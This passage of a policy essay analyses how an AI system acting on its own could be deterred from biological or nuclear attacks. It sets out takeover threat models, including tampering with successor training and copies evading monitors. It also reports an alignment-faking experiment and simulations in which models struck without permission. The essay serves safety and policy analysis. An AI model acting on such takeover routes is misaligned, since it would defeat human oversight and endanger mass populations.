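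Rights might make AI systems independent sooner by letting them buy robots and power stations. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would be harmful if they made a system impossible to defeat when people might otherwise have defeated it. They think the benefits would usually outweigh this harm, because in their model a system without rights is almost certain to attack anyway. That argument is much weaker if an early attack is unlikely. As a safeguard, they suggest that courts stop enforcing an AI system's contracts and property claims if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or have full privacy.

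### Sanctions and a stake in the future

Thompson considers a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In the most favourable case, a government can still punish it by limiting its electricity or computing power, cutting off its internet access or keeping a deposit it has paid as security for good behaviour. The threat is credible only if the punishment would harm people less than leaving the offence unpunished. Mass killing would easily meet this condition as long as survivors could still act. Small thefts might not, so an AI could take a great deal through many thefts, each too small to punish.

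If nobody can punish the AI, it may still hold back because it wants people to go on producing. Let S be what it gains by seizing everything at once, s what it gets in each later period from the ruined economy, and T what it can take in every period if it leaves people enough to keep working. With δ now measuring how much it values the next period compared with the present one, it chooses restraint when

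δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Automation raises s because it lets the AI produce more without people. When s reaches 35, δ must be at least 0.92. Once s is above 40, no amount of patience gives the AI a reason to spare people, because it does better every year without them.

Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. That patience is a reason for caution about training them to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed to make them less likely to seek power. If a system trained this way became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to preserve anything it could use later. This concern is less relevant to an independent actor, which might have no use for people however far ahead it planned.

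Moving to one of the rival AI systems in Thompson's model would not protect people from a disease that spread everywhere. But a rival AI that still needed people would lose its own workers in a pandemic, and it might be able to attack hardware that people could not reach. Such a rival would raise both q and L for the attacker. People would then depend on the rival, however, and Thompson notes that AI systems might collude.

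Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, they could pay it to stop. People would have a strong reason to pay, but such an AI might have no use for the payment.

### Making the two sides more alike

Goldstein proposes giving AI systems vulnerabilities that correspond to human ones. One idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote in 1955 about publishing price lists for acts of war. A list might pair each human city with a compute cluster (a large group of linked chips). If an AI-controlled actor destroyed a city, people would destroy the paired cluster. Both sides would know in advance what counted as an equivalent response, even though the losses were of different kinds.

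A list of which clusters people would destroy in response to each attack could raise q by making a response seem more certain, but it would also show the actor how much it would lose by attacking. In the running example, threatening a cluster worth 50 units to the actor would not protect a city, because 10 + 0.9 × 50 is only 55. To choose an adequate threat, people would have to know how much the actor valued each cluster, and the actor would have a reason to exaggerate those values so that people threatened too little. Choosing an adequate threat against a pandemic would be even harder, since a pandemic would threaten every city at once. If people responded by destroying every cluster, they would have nothing left to threaten.

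Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, possibly Antarctica, so that a war might be confined to its borders. Data centres there would be far from human cities, which would make a threat to strike them more believable. But a territory could give AI systems a place to build their own power supply and industry, and so become independent. Other proposals from Goldstein would instead make it harder for AI systems to unite, such as giving them loyalties to existing human states and building them to different designs. Goldstein also observes that distance, which tends to keep the peace between human states, has no obvious equivalent in a conflict with AI systems.

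Developers could also give AI systems physical or partly biological bodies, so that both sides would have what Goldstein calls "literal skin in the game". A metal body would not be susceptible to disease, and a partly biological one would help only if the weapon could harm it. The system would also have to mind losing the body. If it could continue in another body or in a data centre, L might be no more than the price of a replacement. Bodies that could repair machines would also make AI systems less dependent on human workers. Developers might refuse to build in a weakness that made their products less useful.

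### Making people harder to kill

Deterrence by denial does not require the actor to have weaknesses. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the United States should reduce attackers' confidence that biological weapons will achieve anything. It considers threats of punishment inadequate because attackers can be hard to identify, and argues that governments cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands. The report presents resilience as an alternative to both punishment and denial, but in the inequality resilience works mainly by lowering s, so it belongs with denial here.

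They first recommend early detection. Laboratories would monitor wastewater and sequence the genetic material in samples without looking for a particular pathogen, so that they could find new ones. The government would also invest in producing protective equipment, tests and treatments quickly, and in prototype vaccines for the virus families that seem most dangerous. A national reserve would give it rapid access to private laboratories and factories in an emergency. The reserve would be modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines make aircraft available to the armed forces. Cleaner indoor air could also slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it.

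Sherwood-Randall and colleagues have non-state groups and risk-tolerant governments in mind, but a mask works just as well against a virus that an AI system released. Such defences would also save lives in natural outbreaks. According to the report, COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by an International Monetary Fund estimate, about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

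An AI-controlled actor might aim to prevent people from resisting rather than to kill as many as possible. Defences that kept governments, power crews and armed forces working could therefore lower s even if many other people died. They would also raise q, because more people would remain able to shut down the actor's data centres. But protecting only these workers would leave everyone else exposed, and the actor might regard the deaths as a gain in themselves.

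The main difficulty is that attackers have the advantage. Pathogens multiply by themselves, while defence is slow and expensive and has to cover a whole population. In the running example, defences must reduce the actor's chance of success below 0.1 if it has nothing else to lose. They can be much less reliable if other restraints are present. Suppose the actor would lose 20 units of human labour and expects to lose another 15 to retaliation. The right side is then 45, so defences need only keep its chance of success below 0.45. Defences deter only if the actor knows about them and believes they will work, but they can save lives even when deterrence fails.

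### Whether an AI would switch to another route

Even perfect protection against biological weapons would not remove the actor's reasons for attacking. The actor might look for another way to win, such as persuading officials to give it power, taking over robots or secretly altering the AI systems that will replace it. Total risk would then fall by less than the share biological weapons had contributed.

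Suppose the chance of a successful AI takeover is 20%, and half of this comes from biological attacks. Perfect biodefence would reduce the chance to 10% if the AI systems that would have used biology gave up. If 80% of them switched to methods that worked equally well, the chance would fall only to 18%. If the same share switched but their new methods worked half as often, it would fall to 14%. The value of biodefence as a protection against takeover therefore depends largely on how well the alternatives to biological attacks work.

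Switching to another method of attack could be difficult, especially for the first AI systems able to attack. They might have to become more capable before another method would work, which would give people time to discover the systems' intentions or improve their own defences. Waiting would also be risky if the systems' developers planned to replace them. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might be unable to ensure that its successor shared its goals, so it might prefer to attack early. Removing an early method of attack could prevent a takeover even if later systems would have others.

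An AI system that could work in secret long enough to prepare a biological attack might also be able to tamper with its successor's training, which would not require it to survive the collapse of the society that maintained its hardware. The system might also have less trouble aligning its successor than people had aligning the system, particularly if it devoted more resources to the problem. Gaining people's trust might be easier still. If biological weapons were never the most promising way to take over, making them useless would do less to prevent takeover, although it would still protect people from other attackers.

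### An AI that values human life

An AI system that wants people to live has a reason not to kill them, whatever method is available. Their deaths would be a loss to it even if nobody retaliated, so they belong in k. In the running example, it would hold back if it counted the deaths as a loss of more than 50 units. People would not have to identify it as the attacker, or convince it that they would carry out a threat if it attacked and leave it alone if it complied.

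The AI would not need to care as much about human life if other restraints were also in place. If lost labour and retaliation already brought the right side to 45, a concern for human life worth just over 15 units would be enough. But the concern has to grow with the stakes. If the prize were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the average gain would be 600, and with no other restraints the AI would have to count the deaths as a loss of more than 590 units. Valuing human life would also not stop the AI from taking control without killing anyone. For that, it would have to care about people's freedom as well.

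It is hard to know whether training has produced such goals. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing goals into them directly. Goldstein points out that a system may therefore learn a goal that fits the training but leads to different behaviour in a new situation, and cites Google DeepMind's lists of almost 100 documented cases in which AI systems did something other than what their designers wanted.

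Good behaviour in tests may also be deceptive. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic created a misaligned version of its model Claude to see whether it would hide its goals. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed all its evaluations. This shows that a model can conceal unwanted goals, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, a deadline was enough to end GPT-5.2's restraint, so a model that is cautious in one setting may not be cautious in another. But the simulations did not test whether training had made the models care about people, and the models may have treated the scenarios as fiction.

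The most important situation is one in which an AI system could kill people and keep operating without them. Developers can simulate this, but a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave differently in a real case.

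## Threat models in which the AI system is the actor

Before developers test an AI system for dangerous abilities, they have to decide what kind of attack worries them. Security specialists call a description of such an attack a threat model, and it sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they have access to. For example, a bank worried about burglars who pick locks can buy better locks, but these won't stop an employee who already has a key. If the bank worries more about the employee, it needs a second person to check the safe.

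Most work on AI and mass-casualty weapons considers a human attacker who gets help from an AI system. An AI-controlled actor seeking such a weapon for its own purposes would be more like an insider, because it would already have the knowledge that developers try to keep from outsiders.

### Human attackers with AI help

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Researchers often study these paths separately. For example, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers dangers from human decisions and deliberately leaves out AI systems acting on their own. It ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying weapons in the near term.

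The standard experiment, the human uplift study, also assumes a human attacker. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it, volunteers work on tasks related to an attack, such as drawing up a plan, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts grade the results, and the difference between the groups' grades is the uplift, or how much the model helped.

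Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, discussed who gains most from this help from AI in a January 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Moulange and his colleagues had compared novices, highly capable individuals and groups at three levels of ability. They concluded that AI helps those in the middle most, because a novice may fail however good the advice is and a well-funded expert group may not need any. Who counts as the middle depends on how hard the task is, so AI might make a difference even to a state's weapons programme if it attempts something nobody has ever managed.

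Moulange thought companies had focused too much on novices, partly because students are cheap and plentiful test subjects. Most studies of novices had found little uplift. But Anthropic's studies of biologists with doctorates found little benefit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a meaningful benefit from Claude Opus 4, and a benefit from Claude Opus 4.5 that came close to a limit the company had set in advance.

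Uplift is a sensible measure of how much a model helps people, but it can be misleading about what the model could do by itself. Suppose experts complete a planning task 80% of the time with the internet alone and 84% of the time with a model. The uplift is only 4 points, but the model might be able to complete the task 80% of the time without the experts, who gain little from it only because they are already so good. Uplift can also overstate what a model could do alone. For example, a model might help a novice a great deal by explaining laboratory work that it cannot physically do.

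### How developers and laws divide the risks

The leading AI companies have policies for both dangerous weapons capabilities and AI systems that escape human control, but mostly treat them as separate problems. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for regular risk reports. In one, Anthropic discusses autonomy, including automated AI research, under different threat models from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also distinguishes known weapons from novel ones, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it was worried about.

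OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI is concerned that the first could "reduce barriers to creating and using biological or chemical weapons", which suggests a human user. The framework places problems of human control under self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had also added research categories for models that might hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown.

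These categories affect which precautions a company takes. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, a model with high biological capability needs strong security and, if OpenAI releases it, safeguards against misuse. High cyber capability probably also calls for safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. Knowing how to make a biological weapon would therefore not be enough on its own to require safeguards against misalignment.

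Google DeepMind made a similar division in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. That version had one set of capability levels for misuse, including help with weapons, and a separate, more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to joining the two. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These include incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and incidents in which a model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI system that started a pandemic, or extorted concessions by threatening to start one, would seem to fit the second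 description.

But SB 53 mentions these weapons only as something a model might help with, so a developer could assess weapons and loss of control separately and still cover everything on the list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the law, lists the two as separate categories.

Some precautions work against both human attackers who use AI and AI systems that act on their own. A model that knows too little to help a human attacker is also less able to attack by itself, and strong security makes a model harder to steal and may make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. If a model does have dangerous knowledge, companies can guard against human attackers by training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking what users ask and closing suspicious accounts. But an AI system pursuing its own plan doesn't need a user's request, and it could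 refuse to help users with a dangerous problem while working on that problem for its own purposes. To catch it, a company would have to monitor what the system did, including during work for the company's own staff.

### What changes when the AI is the attacker

The table compares a human attacker with an AI system acting on its own and with a mixed case in which human leaders shelter from a weapon while AI systems run their forces.

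| | Human attacker helped by AI | Sheltered leaders with automated forces | AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim is it? | The attacker's | The leaders' | The system's |
| What limits their ability? | Skill, money and secrecy | The quality of the shelter and the machines | Access to physical equipment |
| Who does the physical work? | The attacker or accomplices | Robots and a small staff | Robots, or people it pays, persuades or deceives |
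| Could a released disease kill them? | Usually | Only if the shelter fails | No, though it could kill workers they need |
| Does it help if models refuse dangerous requests? | Yes | Yes, unless the leaders have a model that obeys | Not by itself |

Human attackers who plan to release a disease have to avoid infecting themselves before they are ready, and many also want to escape afterwards. Some are willing to die, but then they cannot use the results. An AI system could release a disease and survive to pursue its other goals. It would not need to flee if copies were already running elsewhere, although its data centres could still be located.

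An AI system could also wait to act until it needed people less. Human conspirators who wait grow old, run short of money and fall out with each other, while a stored model does not change.

A system with many copies could do the work of a large organisation without recruiting anyone, and copies with the same goals might be less likely to betray each other than human accomplices would be. But more copies also mean more chances of discovery. If a company had a 1% chance of noticing each of 100 plotting copies, and these chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of noticing at least one. It could then examine the rest, since they would share the same weights. The company would be much less likely to notice any of them if every copy knew the same way to avoid notice, because the chances would no longer be independent.

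Physical work would be the main obstacle. An AI system without robots would need people to handle equipment and move materials, and some of them might realise what they were doing. The system might divide the work so that each person saw only a harmless part. It would need fewer people as laboratories became more automated, and Moulange expects automation to widen the range of people who could attempt an attack. A human who lets an AI system carry out most of a project is still the attacker in law, but the project would show that the system could do most of the work itself.

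### Leaders in a shelter

The mixed case can arise even if the AI systems have no goals of their own. Suppose a country's leaders have a well-stocked shelter, and AI systems run the country's army, factories and power stations. The leaders can still die of disease, but there are few enough of them to protect. If they do not care about their citizens and no longer need their labour, a pandemic threatens the leaders only if the shelter fails.

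In the running example, an attack has a 0.6 chance of gaining the leaders 100 units, for an average gain of 60, and they lose 10 units by mounting it. Suppose they value their own survival at 500 units and expect no retaliation. If their shelter has a 20% chance of failing to protect them from their own weapon, they expect to lose another 100 units, for a total of 110, so attacking is a bad idea. If the shelter has only a 5% chance of failing, their total expected loss is 35 units, so they attack. At a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss equals the average gain, and they are indifferent.

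Curran and Eyal's argument that contagious weapons are too dangerous for states to use would therefore be weaker here, even though humans make the decisions. Automated forces would also replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order to kill so many people. An AI system could refuse instead, but leaders planning such an attack would have strong reason to choose one that obeyed.

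These leaders would still be easier to deter than an AI system acting alone. They have bodies, need food and air, and presumably want to come out one day. An enemy that could reach the shelter could threaten them directly, even if threats to their cities no longer deterred them. They would also depend heavily on the AI systems outside. If those systems had goals of their own, or kept following the leaders' instructions after the shelter failed, the country would become an AI-controlled actor with no human leadership.

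### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by working through nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

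Nuclear weapons did not meet their standard. They thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered to target directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team could not rule out human extinction through pathogens. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI system would have to find and kill the survivors. Vermeer calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and thought that a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, also considers combined attacks, in which a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear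 weapons struck the surviving populations.

Changing the climate was the clearest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles, but industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer's team concluded that enough of these gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The team was less sure what AI would contribute, since it would have to organise manufacturing at enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

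In all three cases, RAND's researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things: an aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Overall, they concluded that extinction was not plausible unless an actor intended it, and that even then the actor would have to overcome major constraints. However, Vermeer thought it plausible that developers could create a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

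Needing four things at once makes success less likely, but how much less depends on whether they tend to occur together. If each had a 50% chance of being present and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If the three abilities always occurred together in sufficiently advanced systems, the chance would be 25%.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gives the AI system too little time. Once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the system could take as long as it needed to find isolated survivors, and it could hire people to help. This is a good answer to the problem of scattered communities, but it assumes that the system has already taken control. Vermeer's team asked about the weapons themselves, and much of the difficulty they found was in how the system could get far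 enough before people noticed or the power went out.

The objection also raises a problem for RAND's claim about intent. The team thought nobody could heat the planet that much by accident, because doing so would require hiding the work from people. An AI system that already controlled the world wouldn't need to hide the work, and it could make the planet uninhabitable through industrial pollution because it didn't care about the effects.

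An attacker does not need to be able to cause human extinction for its threats to deter. A government would give up a great deal to avoid a pandemic that killed half its citizens. An AI system could make such a threat without aiming to kill everyone. It would not necessarily need to survive without maintainers either, though people would find the threat easier to believe if it could. The 800,000 survivors in Vermeer's calculation matter greatly to the future of humanity, but they would restrain the attacker only if they could still damage something it valued.

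### What models do when such weapons are available

Researchers have begun to give language models simulated control of mass-casualty weapons. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues also warned that officials might come to follow a model's advice with so little thought that the model was effectively in charge. A state could come under AI control this way without anyone deciding that it should.

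*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined catastrophic decisions more directly. In 14,400 simulations, 12 models acted as autonomous agents in high-stakes situations. The agent had a duty to complete its task and a duty to avoid harm, but it could complete the task only through a catastrophic act such as a nuclear strike. The rate of such acts ranged from 13% to 99% across models. Stronger reasoning often made them more likely, and some agents went ahead without permission or against a superior's order. Not all the acts were attacks; in a laboratory scenario, the catastrophic act was editing human genes.

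In Payne's simulated crises between nuclear powers, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation's accidents turned a lesser attack or a final warning into a full attack. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached it, though it threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

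Payne gives two possible explanations for the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the human taboo against using them may be weaker than it looks. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and perhaps no crisis has yet put leaders under enough pressure to break the taboo. Payne's games had no human comparison group, so they cannot show which explanation is right. However, Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

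In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues reported much more restraint from a newer and larger set of models. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Most of the nuclear responses mentioned earlier were threats. The difference from Payne's results is probably due largely to the format. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision in each scenario, whereas Payne's models played up to 40 turns against opponents that were also escalating.

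Most such experiments concern nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that similar results with biological or chemical weapons would not be surprising. But models have learned from decades of writing about how a state might use a few nuclear weapons to win concessions, and much less has been written about using pandemics that way. Developers also take particular care to train models to refuse requests about biological weapons, and this training might make the models more cautious in a simulation even if it did not change their goals.

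### Why these choices are weak evidence of indifference

A model that launches a simulated nuclear strike may not care about human deaths, or it may care but think that something else matters more, as human leaders have done. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, refusing the catastrophic act meant failing at the task, so the results show what models do under that pressure but are weak evidence of how they would behave with a harmless alternative.

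The instructions can also supply the attitude that the experiment seems to reveal. Payne told the models what kind of leader they were playing, and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was building on a character it had been given. Claude justified a nuclear threat partly by citing a line in its instructions that said the opportunity might not come again. These models could have been playing roles whose attitudes differed from their own.

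Jensen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. A system that gave no weight to deaths as such would have no obvious reason to make this distinction. The models seem to have drawn on what they had learned about each country. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

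Jensen and colleagues also found inconsistency between repeated answers about nuclear weapons. For 24% of prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, and such prompts accounted for 78% of DeepSeek-V3.2's nuclear answers. A single nuclear answer is therefore poor evidence of a settled goal. Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look more decided than it is. When models could reject all the options in a follow-up test, they did so in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or add conditions.

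There is some evidence in the other direction, but good behaviour in a simulation is as hard to interpret as bad behaviour. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, even when it was about to lose. That looks like concern for civilians, but it could also be a habit of speech from training or a way of discouraging retaliation. Gemini threatened an opponent's population centres, which might have been a bluff.

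A better test of indifference would vary the number of deaths and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model can choose between two plans, each with a 60% chance of gaining 100 units, but one would kill a million people and the other nobody. An indifferent model would have no reason to prefer the harmless plan. If the model did prefer that plan, researchers could lower the plan's chance of success until the model switched. A switch at 50% would mean that the model counted a million deaths as a loss of about 10 units, far too little to restrain an actor that could gain a large prize. The result would still depend on the model taking the deaths seriously, but it would measure concern for human life more directly than asking whether the model was willing to fight.

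### Which threat should come first

There are good reasons to put human misuse first. People have already carried out biological and chemical attacks, while no AI system has attempted one for its own purposes. Moulange noted that the US State Department believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons. AI systems also still depend on people. The RAND team concluded that if an AI system killed enough people, its infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down".

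Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%, in line with a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts. If that chance stayed the same every year, it would come to about 10–18% over a decade, and Moulange expects it to rise. There is no equally direct estimate for a biological attack by an AI system acting on its own. Vermeer says that forecasters often give a 0–10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but that figure covers every method and a much longer period. Vermeer also doubts that such forecasts are useful for policy.

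*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that misuse would get worse even if every model refused to help with weapons. If AI produced a century of scientific progress in a decade, human scientists would understand biology well enough to make far more dangerous pathogens, and governments would have less time to prepare. A reader objected that AI might speed up the management of biological research as well as the research. The argument is strongest if defences depend on slow measures such as new buildings, laws and vaccination campaigns.

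One reply to prioritizing misuse is that an attack by an AI system could kill far more people. Another reader of the same post pointed out that no state with enough money to make a world-ending pathogen has wanted the world to end. An uncontrolled pandemic would also endanger most human attackers, which gives them a reason for restraint. An AI system would lack that reason if it were immune to the pathogen, indifferent to human deaths and able to operate without people. If the annual chance were 1.5% for a misuse pandemic and 0.1% for an AI attack, the AI attack would account for more expected deaths if it killed more than 15 times as many people. For example, it would need to kill 300 million people to match the expected deaths from a misuse pandemic that killed 20 million.

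That calculation depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is invented, and the true figure could be much lower while AI systems still need people. The calculation also doesn't show where effort would do the most good. Some people who worry about misaligned AI think an AI system attempting a biological attack would find it so easy that better defences would make no difference. Wiblin put this view to Moulange, who disagreed. If they are right, the effort should go into preventing such a system from existing, but if Moulange is right, many defences against human attackers would also work against an AI system.

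The order might also depend on how fast AI improves, with misuse deserving more attention than AI systems acting on their own if progress is slow, and less if it is fast. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that slow progress leaves a long period in which people can misuse AI-assisted biology and no AI system is powerful enough to stop them. Fast progress shortens that period but leaves less time to make sure AI systems share human goals.

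Developers can't wait to find out whether the threat will come from people misusing an AI system or from the system itself, because safeguards against the system have to be in place before it is capable of an attack. A company that prioritizes misuse could still ask, each time a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, what the model might do with that knowledge without being asked.

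## Controls on access to weapons

An AI system that knows how to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment or a finished weapon, and it usually has to get them from somebody. Governments and suppliers already have many controls on who can obtain them, designed for human applicants. Some of these controls depend much more than others on the applicant being human.

### Punishing and withholding

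Some controls deter by punishment, relying on applicants' fear of prison, large civil damages or the loss of a licence. Others work by denial, blocking access no matter who asks. Examples include guarded vaults, suppliers that check every order, and rules that require two people to turn their keys at the same time.

A court cannot imprison an AI system, and a system that owns nothing cannot pay a fine. Locking weapons in a vault, however, keeps them from robots as well as people.

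People still have to guard stored weapons. A guard might be careless, take a bribe or believe a false story, and the guard's employer might save money by hiring too few people. Fear of punishment helps keep both careful. A law that does not deter an AI system can therefore still stop it from obtaining weapons, by giving the people and firms it must go through a reason to refuse.

An American policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research uses both kinds of control. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that "researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable" for assessing and reporting risky work. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the government will refuse to fund seven categories of experiment,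 and an independent board will review projects that might fall into them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. An AI system with no grant to lose would not be deterred by the ban, but a university would have a strong reason to find out what the AI systems in its laboratories are working on.

### An order placed by an AI agent

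Suppose a small company develops enzymes for washing powder, and its research director gives an AI agent a budget and a goal. The agent designs an enzyme that works in cold water and orders synthetic DNA encoding it from a supplier. The supplier's software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and finds no match. The supplier confirms that the account belongs to the company, and a courier takes the DNA to the laboratory, where a technician starts the experiment.

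Nothing is wrong with this order. But if something were wrong with it, nearly everyone who handled it would have something to lose.

| Who | What they control | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The design and the order | Perhaps nothing it values |
| Research director | The account and the budget | Job, savings, and liberty if they knowingly helped |
| The company | The laboratory and the money | Funding, licences and customers |
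| Developer of the agent | What the model can do and who can use it | Customers and lawsuits |
| DNA supplier | Whether the DNA leaves the building | Approval to sell to many of its customers |
| Screening firm | The check on the sequence | Its official verification |
| Technician and biosafety officer | The physical work | Job, and liberty if they knowingly helped |

The supplier is especially well placed to stop a dangerous order because it sees the order before the DNA exists. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent policies and finds they agree that a supplier should verify every customer's identity. If an order includes a sequence of concern, the supplier should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the DNA. American guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends checking each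 person who receives such DNA and recording every transfer. A supplier can still make these checks when an AI agent places an order for the enzyme company, because they concern the company and its staff.

Whether the supplier carries out checks depends on its own costs. Suppose it fills 10,000 orders a year and each check costs $10, so skipping them would save $100,000 a year. If an inspector's test order would reveal this and cost the supplier $5 million in lost contracts, skipping the checks makes sense only if the supplier thinks its chance of exposure is below 2%. An inspection programme that caught one careless supplier in five would be more than enough to deter it. This calculation would be the same if every customer were an AI agent with nothing to fear.

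### What the law requires of DNA suppliers

DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* how an industry group then standardised the checks and the American government issued its first guidance in 2010. They count 3 federal actions on screening in the 12 years to 2018, and 18 in the four years from the start of 2022.

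On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains that certified suppliers must screen orders with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and screening tools, whereas the government previously relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

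The policy restricts access to DNA most directly by requiring benchtop DNA synthesis machines to reject any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. This restriction applies regardless of what the user fears or whether the user is human. Under the policy, a violation can also lead to a loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving more. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so the penalties can affect the institution that owns the machine and employs the people who work with it.

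The policy will not be fully in force until October 2027, and a later administration could revise it because it is an executive policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every provider that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. Support for such a law is unusually broad. The signatories of an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as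 well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI developers have an interest in a safeguard that still works when their own have failed, and others would bear most of its cost.

American rules also influence suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to follow American screening rules to keep those customers, so the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

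Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders is still voluntary in the United Kingdom. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to all users and providers in the country. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, providers should verify the customer's identity for every order under this guidance and have customers update their details every 18 months. For some sequences, the customer must also show legal authority to have them. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering new legislation and one option was to add screening to existing laws.

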